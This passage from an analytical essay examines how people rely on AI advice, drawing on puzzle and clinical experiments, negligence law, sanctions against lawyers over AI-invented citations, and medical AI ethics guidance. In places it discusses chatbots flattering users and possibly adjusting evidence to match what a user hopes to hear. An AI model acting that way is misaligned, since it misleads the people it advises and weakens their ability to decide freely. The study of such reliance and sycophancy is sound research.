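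In their first study, 359 people each tried seven such puzzles in a laboratory. 121 worked alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot on any question and were free to ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer about half of the questions correctly and confidently give the tempting wrong answer to the rest. The participants didn't know this (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). Those with access opened the chatbot on just over half of the questions.

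In the second study, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. In the third, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. The table shows how often participants followed the chatbot's advice after consulting it.

| Condition | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference in points |
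|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Study 3, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Study 3, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

With no deadline and no reward, people followed wrong advice nearly as often as right advice. Under time pressure they followed it slightly more often, though the change from the untimed group could be due to chance.

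These figures overstate the harm the chatbot did, because its wrong answers were tempting ones that some participants would have given anyway. In the first study, when people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they followed it about 80 times in 100 and probably got a few of the other 20 wrong as well. But people who worked alone got about 54 in 100 wrong. If the two groups were equally good at the puzzles, the bad advice led to around 30 more wrong answers in 100, or fewer if people mostly consulted the chatbot about puzzles they found hard.

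Access to the chatbot slightly raised people's total scores, even though it was wrong half the time, because its correct answers helped more than its wrong answers hurt. People with access got 71.0% right on the questions where the chatbot was correct and 31.5% where it was wrong, or about 51% overall. Those without access got 45.8%.

Confidence rose more than accuracy. People with the chatbot were on average 77.0% confident in their answers, compared with 65.3% for people without it. Chatbot users who happened to get more wrong advice were not measurably less confident. In the third study, which recorded confidence after each answer, people were about as sure after wrong advice as after right advice. However, the answers they felt surer of were still more likely to be correct.

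An assessor could fairly expect people to catch many of these mistakes, because the answers are easy to check. If the pen costs 20 cents, the notebook costs $2.20 and the two together cost $2.40, which is too much. But participants in the first study faced no penalty for wrong answers, so they had little reason to check.

The third study suggests that many people could have caught the errors but didn't try. Shaw and Nave assigned people to its two groups at random, so the groups should have been about equally able at the start. Yet people who received payment and feedback rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. This is good evidence that people don't always use their ability to judge advice. But payment and feedback came together, and the feedback showed people that the chatbot made mistakes. Some of the difference may therefore come from this new reason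 to doubt the chatbot, rather than from trying harder.

The label "surrender" is less well supported. Across the studies, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time, which the paper counts as surrender. In 19.7% of cases they rejected its advice and answered correctly, which the paper counts as "cognitive offloading", meaning they delegated some of the thinking to the AI but kept control. In the remaining 7.1% they rejected the advice and still got the answer wrong. Surrender is supposed to describe how someone thinks, but this measure depends on the result. It counts a person who sensibly delegated a trivial puzzle as having surrendered if the chatbot happened to be wrong, and it leaves out anyone who copied a correct answer without reading the question.

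People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice. Intelligence predicted this less consistently. In the first study, participants who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test were better at resisting wrong advice, but in the second, scores didn't predict whether participants followed the chatbot.

### Doctors who saw planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output of automated systems. The trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted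 errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Reviewers scored each doctor's reasoning without knowing which group the doctor was in. Doctors given sound AI recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Doctors given sound recommendations listed the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed ones.

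The paper concludes that voluntary deference to flawed AI output is a critical risk to patients. That is a fair conclusion about outcomes, but the doctors seem to have relied on the AI less uncritically than it suggests. If they had copied every recommendation, and each planted error pointed to a wrong diagnosis, they would have been right in only half of the cases. They were right in about three-quarters. If they did as well as the other group on the three cases with sound advice, they got about 62% of the flawed cases right, so the planted errors misled them fairly often but not in most cases. Some of them may have got the flawed cases right only because they never looked at the recommendation, which would be little evidence that they could judge it.

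Every doctor in the trial had taken the course and had access to ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice, or whether the course helped. ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, which matters less than usual because the researchers chose the errors. But a newer model's own mistakes may be rarer and harder to spot, and doctors might respond to them differently.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* used a similar design with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in three of six cases. One group saw only ChatGPT's recommendations. The other also saw its accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. The second group scored 7.6 points higher, though the true difference could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

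This trial comes close to directly testing the definition of uncritical deference. The researchers added signs that some advice was wrong, and at least some doctors evidently responded, which a wholly uncritical follower would not have done. But the traffic light was based on the average rating from three other language models, so a doctor could have stopped deferring to the first AI by deferring to those models instead, without thinking about the patient.

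### An adviser trained for different conditions

A system can also give bad advice without anyone planting errors in it if people use it in conditions it wasn't built for. Von Felten and colleagues tested this with imaginary patients who had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. They trained one AI on a balanced set of cases and another on a set with too many cases of dengue. Developers might produce the second kind of set by accident if they collected their data during a dengue outbreak, and an AI trained on it would then diagnose dengue too often in an ordinary winter.

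The participants were worse at telling when to follow the AI trained on too many dengue cases. With the balanced AI, they got better at this over time. The study also found that the AI's bias and a common human one reinforced each other. People tend to neglect how rare a disease is when they judge how likely someone is to have it. In the paper's example, 1% of women screened for breast cancer have it, and the test detects 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, 8 with cancer and 99 without it will test positive, so only about 7% of those who test positive have the disease. Someone who overlooks how rare a disease is will find an AI's warning about it far too convincing.

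An attentive user has a clue here that the puzzle solvers lacked, since it is odd for one adviser to diagnose a rare disease repeatedly. Noticing this is part of the process of judging advice and requires no knowledge of how the AI works. But the experiment had 46 laypeople judge invented patients, so it doesn't show how often people miss such clues in ordinary life. The AI was also a simple classifier, not a chatbot that might have argued for its diagnosis.

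### Rejecting good advice

Cases where people don't follow good advice are easy to overlook. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to label 1,339 reports in a database of AI incidents, and found that reports of over-reliance had become more numerous as AI spread and remained a sizeable share of all incidents. But such a database will rarely include a case in which a patient ignored a chatbot's correct warning, because the AI worked.

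Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for people's reluctance to use a system, often after seeing it make a mistake. Ibrahim and colleagues list other reasons why people rely on machines too little, including an inflated view of their own ability and discomfort with automation. Ignoring a chatbot after catching it in an error is sensible only if the error helps predict how well it will answer the next question, or if the person can do at least as well without it.

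In the first puzzle study, people who had consulted the chatbot also rejected 7.3% of its correct answers. In the second, they rejected 19.7% when they had unlimited time and 32.6% when they had 30 seconds.

People in the first study lost far more by not asking the chatbot. Of the questions it would have answered correctly, they still got 29% wrong. Rejected advice can explain only about 4 of those 29 percentage points, because they consulted the chatbot on just over half of the questions and rarely overruled it. Nearly all the rest must have come from questions on which they didn't consult it.

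Whether it was a mistake not to ask the chatbot depends on how reliable it was. In the second study, people who had unlimited time and used the chatbot at most once got 51.5% of the questions right. Frequent users got 80.0% right when the chatbot was correct and 20.4% when it was wrong, an average of about 50%. The people who rarely or never used the chatbot scored no worse because the researchers had made half of its answers wrong.

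If the chatbot had been right 95% of the time and everyone had behaved the same way, the frequent users would have scored 77% and the people who ignored it would still have scored 51.5%. Ignoring it would have led to lower scores than frequent use once the chatbot was right more than about 52% of the time. These are rough estimates, because people chose how often to use the chatbot and the two groups may differ in other ways. Still, an experiment in which half the advice is wrong makes ignoring advice look wiser than it would be with most chatbots people use.

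In late 2023, Goh, Weng and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial that compared doctors who could use a language model with doctors who had only conventional resources. The doctors who used the model reasoned significantly worse about the cases than the model did alone. They may have rejected its correct suggestions, but it has also been suggested that they lacked practice in writing prompts, in which case some of them never received good advice. An assessor would conclude that doctors who dismissed a sound diagnosis without a reason relied on the AI badly, while those who wrote poor prompts may only have needed practice. The model is about three years old, so the size of the gap is probably different for current models.

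In the Pakistani trial, even the doctors who received AI recommendations with no planted errors put the wrong diagnosis first in nearly one case in ten. If those recommendations were all correct, then in those cases the doctors ignored or rejected an answer that would have helped them.

Accepting too much AI advice and accepting too little can come from the same belief. For *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, Milella and Cabitza (2026) surveyed 610 people recruited through computer science courses in Milan and the students' contacts. One scale included the statements "Automated systems have 100% perfect performance" and "If an automated system makes a mistake, then it is completely useless". A person who agrees with both will follow a system blindly until its first visible error and ignore it afterwards. Respondents who trusted automation more were also more willing to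 defer to AI, including in criminal justice and hiring. However, they answered between 2022 and early 2024 and were asked about hypothetical situations, so the results show what people then said they would do.

An assessor can use the same signs for people who reject advice. A man who rejects right and wrong advice at the same rate is not exercising judgment, even if he feels independent. He should be able to say what would make him accept a chatbot's recommendation, such as a doctor or a published guideline agreeing with it. If nothing would, he is as unresponsive to evidence as someone who accepts everything.

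### Personal advice and what people did with it

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve*, studied how people treat advice about their own lives, which experiments with puzzles and invented patients can't show. Working at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, they recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain. Most participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. The researchers told everyone to treat the advice with caution. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group.

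People followed advice with serious consequences about as often as trivial advice, and the rate stayed above 60% for both serious advice and severe problems. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users didn't adjust their reliance to the stakes, but the evidence doesn't quite establish this. People should check advice more carefully when the stakes are higher, but they should still follow it if it passes the check. The study shows what people did with the advice, but not whether they had checked it with anyone else. People with the most severe problems were also the least likely to follow it, at 62%.

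Most of the advice also seems to have been sensible. The researchers used a filter to catch harmful messages before anyone saw them, and their review found that only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful. A person who follows three-quarters of such advice might be relying on it well. People who asked the chatbot more questions and raised more objections were not clearly more or less likely to follow its advice. They may have objected only as a formality, or the chatbot may have answered their objections well.

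Younger people, religious believers and experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow the advice. This goes against the common assumption that it is old or inexperienced users who defer too easily. But most of the advice was safe, so following it more often is not necessarily a fault.

Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Those who followed the advice felt better than those who didn't, but this was equally true of people who had followed advice about hobbies. People who act on advice may be more ready to change their lives.

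Judged by outcomes, the advice neither helped nor harmed people on average compared with a chat about hobbies. An assessor can learn little from that average about whether any one person decided well. The study also can't show whether the quarter who didn't follow the advice were wrong not to, since they may have known something about their lives that the chatbot didn't. It relied on people's own reports of what they had done after one short conversation with a 2024 model. People who talk to a newer chatbot every day, especially people in distress, might respond quite differently.

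### When influence makes a choice less voluntary

A person might understand an AI's advice and still not accept it freely. Consent has to be voluntary, and a chatbot may undermine that by influencing its user in ways he doesn't notice, even though it is unlikely to threaten him.

Persuading someone with relevant reasons, however effectively, is compatible with a voluntary choice because the person can judge whether the reasons are good. If a chatbot convinces Daniel to avoid surgery by accurately describing the risk of incontinence, it has changed his mind in the way his urologist might have. Manipulation relies on things that have little to do with the merits of the choice, such as flattery, false urgency or a hidden omission. A chatbot that told Daniel only about the harms of surgery could manipulate him without saying anything false.

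Manipulation usually implies intent, and a chatbot may not intend anything. Intent matters a great deal for deciding who is to blame, which could be the company that trained the chatbot to please its users. It matters less for deciding whether Daniel chose freely, because the influence on him would be the same either way. But people are always under some influence of this kind when they choose. A pleasant waiting room or a doctor's kind manner can also make a patient more agreeable, and nobody thinks this invalidates the patient's consent. For the chatbot's influence to invalidate Daniel's consent, it has to be strong enough that he would probably have chosen differently if he had received the same facts without it.

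Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, gave people advice on a moral dilemma, sometimes with an argument and sometimes without. People followed the advice as readily without an argument as with one. The same was true when the researchers attributed the advice to a human moral adviser. They suggest that people welcome any advice as an easy way to escape a dilemma.

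This counts against the idea that people follow chatbots because their arguments are plausible. It doesn't show manipulation, though, because someone who finds it hard to choose between two options may reasonably let an outsider decide, much as they might toss a coin. It does suggest that the participants were deferring rather than judging the reasons, and no track record could justify that on a moral question. The experiment also can't show whether people would care as little about the reasons if they had to live with the result.

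Flattery is a more obvious worry. Chatbots can be sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with users and praise them. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this reinforces what people already believe and discourages them from examining it. In the British trial, sycophancy as a whole didn't predict whether people followed the advice. But when the researchers analysed its parts separately, people followed the advice more often after conversations with more flattery. This is weak evidence that flattery makes people follow advice, because the researchers looked for the pattern only after the main analysis and because users help to shape their own conversations. Someone keen to change their life may attract more praise from a chatbot and also be more likely to act on its advice. To tell whether the flattery itself has an effect, researchers would have to decide at random who receives it.

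The experiment did randomise whether the chatbot had personal information about the user. When it did, 77.7% of people followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it didn't. People may have followed personalised advice more often because it suited them better, which is a good reason, or because the chatbot seemed to know them, which is a poor one. The personalised group reported slightly higher well-being at the follow-up than the others who had received personal advice. This fits the first explanation, but the difference was too small to show which is right.

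If Daniel did begin with "can I avoid surgery?", he told the chatbot what he hoped to hear. He could check whether it was only pleasing him by starting a new conversation and saying that he wants the cancer out. The recommendation may well change, since the right choice depends on what he wants, but the facts shouldn't. If the chatbot quotes a low risk of metastasis when he seems to fear surgery and a high one when he seems to want it, for the same test results, it is adjusting the evidence to suit him.

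## Relying on AI advice when others bear the consequences

If Daniel chooses surveillance because a chatbot recommended it, he will live with the result himself. He would also live with the result if his urologist had recommended surveillance because a chatbot told her to. A competent patient may decide even by tossing a coin, because the freedom to choose badly protects people from interference in their own lives. That freedom doesn't entitle anyone to be careless with another person's life, so a doctor may not decide for a patient that way.

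A professional also has less reason to check advice if someone else will suffer when it is wrong. In the earlier calculation, a call to an expert cost 50 and saved the caller an average of 300. A lawyer who skips the call saves the 50, and her client bears the expected loss of 300. The client can't easily protect himself, because he hired her to judge things he can't. People who face a judge or a benefits officer are in an even weaker position. Daniel can see another urologist, but a defendant can't choose another judge or decline his sentence.

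For these reasons, a professional has to use her ability to judge the advice, not just have it. This usually means checking the advice and being ready to give reasons for following it.

### The standard of an ordinary competent professional

An assessor of capacity looks at what a particular person can do, whereas negligence law compares that person with a reasonably competent person doing the same job. Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that in England, a doctor who does her best but falls below the ordinary standard is still negligent. The law also holds her to any special knowledge she has, so if she knows that a scan-reading system does badly on children, she has to act on that even if her colleagues don't know it.

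A doctor isn't liable merely because her choice turned out to be wrong. In the leading case, *Bolam* (1957), doctors had given a patient electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or restraints, and the convulsions injured him severely. Medical practice varied at the time, and the court found no negligence, because a doctor may follow any practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords held that the accepted practice must also have a logical basis. So a doctor who follows an AI's advice because everyone in her department does has a defence only if there is a logical basis for doing so.

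This is a process standard that includes a minimum level of skill. Judges consider how likely the harm was, how bad it would have been, how much of a burden preventing it would have been, and how useful the activity was. The American judge Learned Hand combined the first three factors in a formula, which says that a person should take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of the loss multiplied by the size of the loss. This is the same comparison used earlier to decide when to call an expert. Berz treats the formula only as an aid to thinking, since English courts don't apply it, and she points out that a doctor using an opaque system may have no good figures to put into it.

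### What the rules ask of doctors and hospitals

In 2026 the American College of Physicians (ACP), a professional body for specialists in internal medicine, published a position paper on the ethics of AI. epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026) summarises its four positions:

1. AI must support the relationship between patients and doctors.
2. Doctors must keep up the skills of caring for patients and learn new ones for using AI.
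3. AI must support doctors' independent clinical judgment, not replace it.
4. Doctors must work with hospitals to find and reduce bias in AI systems.

The third position is the most important for judging reliance, but "independent" could mean two things. It could mean that doctors should put their own opinion first whenever they disagree with an AI, but this could harm patients, since overruling a more accurate adviser usually lowers accuracy. It could also mean that doctors should be able to tell whether the AI's output applies to the patient in front of them, which is a more sensible requirement. This fits the paper's recommendation elsewhere that doctors explain what a system does and whether it suits a given patient, as they already do with trial results. They can do that without knowing how a neural network works.

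The ACP also treats deskilling, the loss of skills through disuse, as an ethical problem. A doctor who stops reading scans may lose the ability to notice when the AI has misread one, and the patient bears the consequences. Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) reports that the ACP is particularly worried about trainees and less experienced doctors. Although a patient's capacity matters only at the time of the decision, a doctor has a duty to stay competent between decisions, including during the years when the AI gives her little practice.

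The paper says that any time AI saves should go to patients, and that hospitals shouldn't expect doctors to see more of them. This also matters for reliance, because a doctor with no spare time can't check much. But some of what the ACP asks for doesn't exist yet, such as standard labels that summarise a model's basic features. Without them, a doctor may have to decide from very little information whether a system suits her patient.

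The EU has put similar demands into law. Its AI Act treats many medical AI systems as "high-risk". Article 13 requires developers to state how accurate such a system should be and how they tested it. Article 14 requires them to design it so that people can oversee it and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor how the system works, and to keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

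Berz gives August 2026 as the date when most of the Act begins to apply. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, a hospital that puts an untrained person in charge of such a system doesn't break these rules, though it may still be negligent.

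### Lawyers who cited invented cases

American judges have seen many briefs that cite nonexistent cases, often invented by a chatbot. They have mostly applied the simple rule that lawyers must check what they file. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, a federal appeals court found over two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations of fact in two lawyers' briefs. The judges ordered each lawyer to pay $15,000, plus their opponents' legal fees and double costs. A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, *Lawyers Citing Nonexistent Cases Ordered to Pay Opponents' Attorney Fees, Double Costs* (2026), quotes the court's ruling that filings should contain no citation, whatever its source, that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified". The lawyers never gave a serious answer when the judges asked whether they had used AI. As Mondaq's *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys For Fake Citations* points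 out, the judges presumably still don't know, and they didn't need to know to punish them.

The duty also applies to a lawyer who leaves the research to someone else. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$10K Fine for Lawyer Who Filed Brief Apparently Containing Many Hallucinations* (2026) covers *Doiban*, an Oregon case in which a lawyer filed a brief without checking the cases himself. The brief cited at least 15 invented cases and contained at least nine invented quotations. The lawyer said that he had been seriously ill, that his staff had used an unverified search engine, and that his office didn't allow AI for legal research. The judges accepted his account for the purpose of setting the penalty but still fined him $10,000.

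Under an outcome standard, a lawyer could reply that the law was just as the brief described it. That was more or less true in *Dec v. Mullin*, another federal appeal. The lawyer had copied two nonexistent cases and a false quotation from somebody else's brief to support a legal standard that nobody disputed. National Law Review's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) reports that the judges only admonished the lawyer, partly because the standard was undisputed and partly because the mistake was unintentional and the lawyer was sorry. The judges in *Whiting* firmly rejected the idea that real support for a legal point cancels the harm of citing a fake case. The two rulings are compatible if being right about the law can reduce the penalty but can't excuse the failure to check.

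It is usually hard to find out afterwards how someone reached a decision, but it is much easier when they have cited an invented case. In *Schlichter v. Kennedy*, a California lawyer blamed four false citations on clerical errors and a breakdown in his checking. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's "Repeated Claims That the Spurious Citations Resulted from Clerical Errors"* (2025), the judges reasoned that looking up the volume and page numbers would have shown him that the cases didn't exist, and looking up the names would have led him to real cases that didn't support his argument. They therefore didn't believe he had done either. An assessor can reason the same way about any AI error that a basic check would have caught, but not about a subtle error that a careful person could easily miss.

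A lawyer can also check a brief without finding out whether its citations are real. In *Flycatcher*, a trademark case in New York, a lawyer ran his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, and 14 of the 60 cases in it didn't exist. When the judge ordered him to explain, his answer contained another false citation, and so did the next brief he tried to file. *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says the judge didn't object to lawyers using AI but found that this one had acted in bad faith. She entered a default judgment, so his client lost the case without a trial. She later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the attorney who had reported the false citations. The client couldn't reasonably have been expected to look up 60 cases, since it was paying a lawyer to do that sort of work.

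It is fair to expect lawyers to check every citation because looking up a case is quick and gives a definite answer. Doctors have no database that shows whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour, so judges can't require them to verify every AI output in the same way and have to consider whether relying on it was reasonable.

### When following a diagnostic system is negligent

Berz imagines a clinician who uses an AI system designed to detect brain tumours early. The system finds nothing, so she orders no further tests. The patient does have a tumour, and the delay causes irreversible harm.

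Berz thinks the clinician is probably not negligent if she used the system as intended and an official body had recommended it. In England this could be the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments and medical technologies. Even good systems miss some tumours, so the miss alone doesn't prove that she was careless. Her position would be weaker in any of these circumstances:

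- The patient belonged to a group on which nobody had tested the system, or the case was more complex than those it was built for.
- The patient's history or laboratory results pointed to a tumour.
- The system's own display contradicted its conclusion, for instance by highlighting an irrelevant part of the scan.
- A mistake could be fatal and the system gave no intelligible reason for its output.

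A clinician might have to order conventional tests before relying on an AI system. But if an examination or another test independently supports the AI's conclusion, she can reasonably rely on it even if nobody can explain how the AI reached it.

These warning signs are much like Lange's grounds for withholding deference. Daniel would be foolish to ignore them in making his own decision, but his urologist might have to pay damages if she ignored them when advising him. Berz covers systems that analyse medical data, but not chatbots. A doctor who types a patient's symptoms into a general-purpose chatbot is unlikely to have a NICE recommendation to support her, so she would need other good evidence for whatever she does next.

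### When ignoring good advice is negligent

A doctor can also harm a patient by rejecting correct advice. Michael Froomkin and colleagues predicted in 2019 that once machines were demonstrably better than human diagnosticians, malpractice law would require doctors to use them in some areas of diagnosis. Berz doesn't think better average results are enough. She says English doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI, and thinks one should arise only if it is lawful to use the system, a body like NICE has endorsed it, and the doctor can make sense of the particular output. A doctor who then departed from the advice would have to give a good reason, such as the patient being unlike those the system was designed for, rather than a vague dislike of AI.

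Her main argument is that a system can be better on average without being better in the case at hand. In an invented example, doctors find 80 of every 100 tumours and an AI finds 85, made up of 77 that the doctors also found and 8 of the 20 that they missed. If a doctor missed your tumour, there would be a 40% chance that the AI would have found it. An English claimant has to show that the doctor's breach more likely than not caused the harm, so you would lose on these figures, even though the AI is better on average. You might do better if the hospital still had the scan and the same version of the AI was still available, because an expert could then run the AI on your scan. The result would be much stronger evidence than an average.

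Berz also argues that a system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform a particular doctor. This is less convincing, because English law otherwise gives little weight to an individual doctor's skill. A weak doctor can't excuse a mistake by saying that she did her best, so it would be odd to let a confident doctor ignore the system because she believes she is above average. She would need measured results to support that belief.

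The requirement that the doctor be able to interpret the output is also debatable. Fok and Weld found that most explanations don't help people check an AI's answer, and a map of the areas that influenced the AI doesn't show whether one of them contains a tumour. If an opaque system had an excellent record with similar patients, people could die if doctors were allowed to ignore it because it gave no explanation. Berz worries that good average results may hide poor ones for ethnic minorities and people with rare conditions. This is a serious concern, but testing the system on those groups would address it more directly than explaining individual outputs.

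A duty to consider good advice is easier to justify than a duty to obey it. Berz cites a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups that combined humans and AI did better than either alone, because humans and AI made different mistakes. A doctor loses that benefit if she never looks at the AI's output or always copies it. For now, though, the law gives her some reason to be too cautious about acting on AI advice. She is fairly safe if she follows accepted practice, but she may have to defend herself in court if she departs from it because of a new AI system and the patient is harmed.

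### Giving reasons and keeping records

A patient with capacity may refuse treatment for no reason, but a doctor who follows or rejects an AI's recommendation should have a reason, and Berz thinks the doctor should record it along with the AI's output. Judges and officials need to give reasons so that people can challenge their decisions. If an officer refuses someone a benefit and says only that an AI gave the claim a high risk score, the claimant can't tell which fact to dispute.

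Missing records can count against the person who should have kept them. In *Keefe* (2010), an employer had not taken compulsory noise measurements, so the court viewed the claimant's evidence more favourably. But in *Shawe-Lincoln* (2012) the judge refused to infer anything from a missing call log, because nobody had a duty to preserve it. Berz argues that courts could extend these principles to a hospital that deletes its AI's outputs. The AI Act's logging rules will strengthen that argument in the EU once they apply.

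A doctor can write down a reason without having thought about the AI's advice. She may have copied it from the AI, or added it after something went wrong. An assessor learns almost nothing from a note like "AI result considered". A note is much better evidence that she thought about the advice if she wrote it before the outcome was known and included something about the patient that the AI didn't have.

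### Telling patients about the AI

In Cohen's reading, American law mostly lets doctors use AI without telling their patients. In England, doctors have to disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable person would consider significant. Berz believes that patients don't need the technical details but are entitled to know when AI plays a meaningful part in their diagnosis or treatment, especially if it largely replaces the doctor's judgment or makes up for expertise the doctor lacks.

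Berz thinks doctors may have to tell a patient if they know that a system works less well for people like him. She is less sure that they must tell him if nobody has tested the system on such people, because the law requires doctors to disclose known risks but not every uncertainty. This may be legally right, but it gives hospitals a reason not to test their systems on minority patients, since testing could reveal weaknesses that doctors might then have to disclose.

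The ACP recommends leaning towards telling patients about AI use because AI is new and many patients are uneasy about it. Psychiatric Times reports that the ACP paper cites a survey in which nearly 60% of Americans were uncomfortable with the idea of their doctor relying on AI. Doctors could start with simple facts, such as the fact that software is recording the appointment to write the notes. ICT&health's *ACP sets ethical guideposts for AI in medical practice* (2026) notes that there is still no consensus on when and how to tell patients. The ACP's argument depends partly on AI being new, so it may apply to fewer uses as patients get used to them.

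Telling patients about an AI system can't make up for the system being bad. *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (Spector-Bagdady and London, 2025) compares a chatbot that screens people for depression with an automatic warning that a hospital patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A patient can reasonably choose whether to talk to the chatbot, but usually neither the patient nor the doctor can opt out of the sepsis warning. The paper argues that the hospital needs good evidence that each system is safe and effective before using it, and should only then consider whether it requires consent. Cohen had suggested that the legal duty to disclose is probably strongest when a doctor lacks good grounds for believing the AI. Spector-Bagdady and London reply that asking for the patient's permission doesn't make it ethical to use an AI that the doctor has reason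 to think is faulty.

When an AI system has a known weakness, whether to disclose it or not use the system depends on the alternative. Suppose an AI finds 90% of tumours in most patients but only 80% in people with a certain rare condition. If doctors working alone would find 70% in people with the condition, it makes sense to use the AI and tell these patients about its weakness. If doctors would find 85%, they shouldn't rely on the AI for these patients, even if a patient consents.

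Daniel has another reason to want to know whether his urologist used AI. If she consulted the same model as his chatbot, her agreement is weaker evidence that the chatbot is right.

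## Acting on the verdict

An assessor may find that a person couldn't make a decision, that they could but relied on AI advice badly, or that the adviser misled them. What other people may do next depends on the finding:

- **No capacity:** Other people should first help the person to decide. Someone else may decide for them only if that help fails.
- **Capacity, but poor reliance:** Other people may warn the person, explain and offer help, but the decision normally stands.
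- **A faulty adviser:** The company or hospital that provides it has to correct it, and may owe something to anyone who came to harm.

If ChatGPT did tell the man with bromism to put sodium bromide on his food, he was careless not to check, but OpenAI also had a dangerous fault to fix. Correcting the model would have protected everyone who asked a similar question, whereas teaching him to check would have protected only him. The provider should therefore fix bad advice even if a more careful user would have caught the mistake. Users can help by saving the conversation and reporting it. This man's doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, so nobody could tell what needed fixing.

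### Support before substitution

*AIs as Substitute Decision-Makers*, by the law professors Kerr and Gruben, describes how a substitute usually decides for a patient who lacks capacity. The substitute follows any wishes the patient expressed while capable. If there are none, the substitute goes by the patient's known values and beliefs, or by the patient's best interests if those are unknown too. The law gives priority to someone the patient appointed or a close relative, but a court can appoint a stranger if nobody else is available.

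Even a kind substitute takes the decision away from the patient. The UN disability committee wants to replace substitutes with supported decision-making, in which the patient makes the final choice. She enters the arrangement freely, and a supporter, or a "circle of support" of relatives and friends, meets her regularly to talk through what each option would lead to. In an Australian study, people with brain injuries or intellectual disabilities reported that such support gave them more confidence and control over their lives. But the studies so far are few and small.

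A chatbot can be part of this support. *Consent-GPT* (Allen, Earp and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary app that explains sterilisation to a patient called Jane in the weeks before her operation. In a simulated conversation, Jane admits she has doubts but doesn't want to upset her partner. The app replies that the decision should be primarily about her and suggests talking to her doctor. The doctor receives a transcript and confirms her consent on the day of the operation.

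A chatbot can also become a substitute without anyone choosing to make it one, and Kerr and Gruben worry about this happening to doctors. They borrow the term "agentic shift" from Stanley Milgram, a psychologist who studied obedience. He used it for the change that occurs when people stop feeling responsible for an outcome and see themselves as carrying out somebody else's decision. Kerr and Gruben compare it to following a satnav even when you are fairly sure the car is going the wrong way. They hypothesize that diagnostic AI will affect doctors similarly, but offer no direct evidence.

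The same could happen to a patient. Suppose a woman with a learning disability uses a chatbot to put her hospital letters into plain English, and later starts asking it which appointments to keep and which tablets to take. Every decision looks like hers because she types the questions and acts on the answers, but the chatbot may in effect be deciding for her. Unlike a legal substitute decision-maker, it has no duty to follow her wishes.

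Her sister could find out who is deciding by asking her what she wants and comparing her answer with what she does. If she follows the chatbot even when its advice conflicts with what she wants, the chatbot is in practice deciding for her. She could keep the chatbot but go back to using it for explanations, and talk through the choices with her sister.

A relative who has to decide for someone else can also use a chatbot to understand the options. But it can't tell Daniel's wife what he would have wanted, except by repeating what she has told it about him.

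### Why not overrule a careless decision?

If other people may only warn a competent person, he will sometimes come to harm that they could have prevented. A mild paternalist would also let them interfere if the interference is slight, the danger is serious, and the person is mistaken only about how to get what he wants. The man with bromism wanted to be healthier, and he would probably have been grateful later if a friend had secretly replaced his sodium bromide with table salt.

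This is a strong case for paternalism, because the man's values weren't unusual and the friend would have been serving them. But the friend can tell him that the bromide is poisonous, which would very likely be enough. If he carries on after a clear warning, he is less likely to be simply mistaken. He may care more about his experiment than the friend realised, in which case the decision is his. Or the bromide may already have affected his mind, in which case someone should assess his capacity again.

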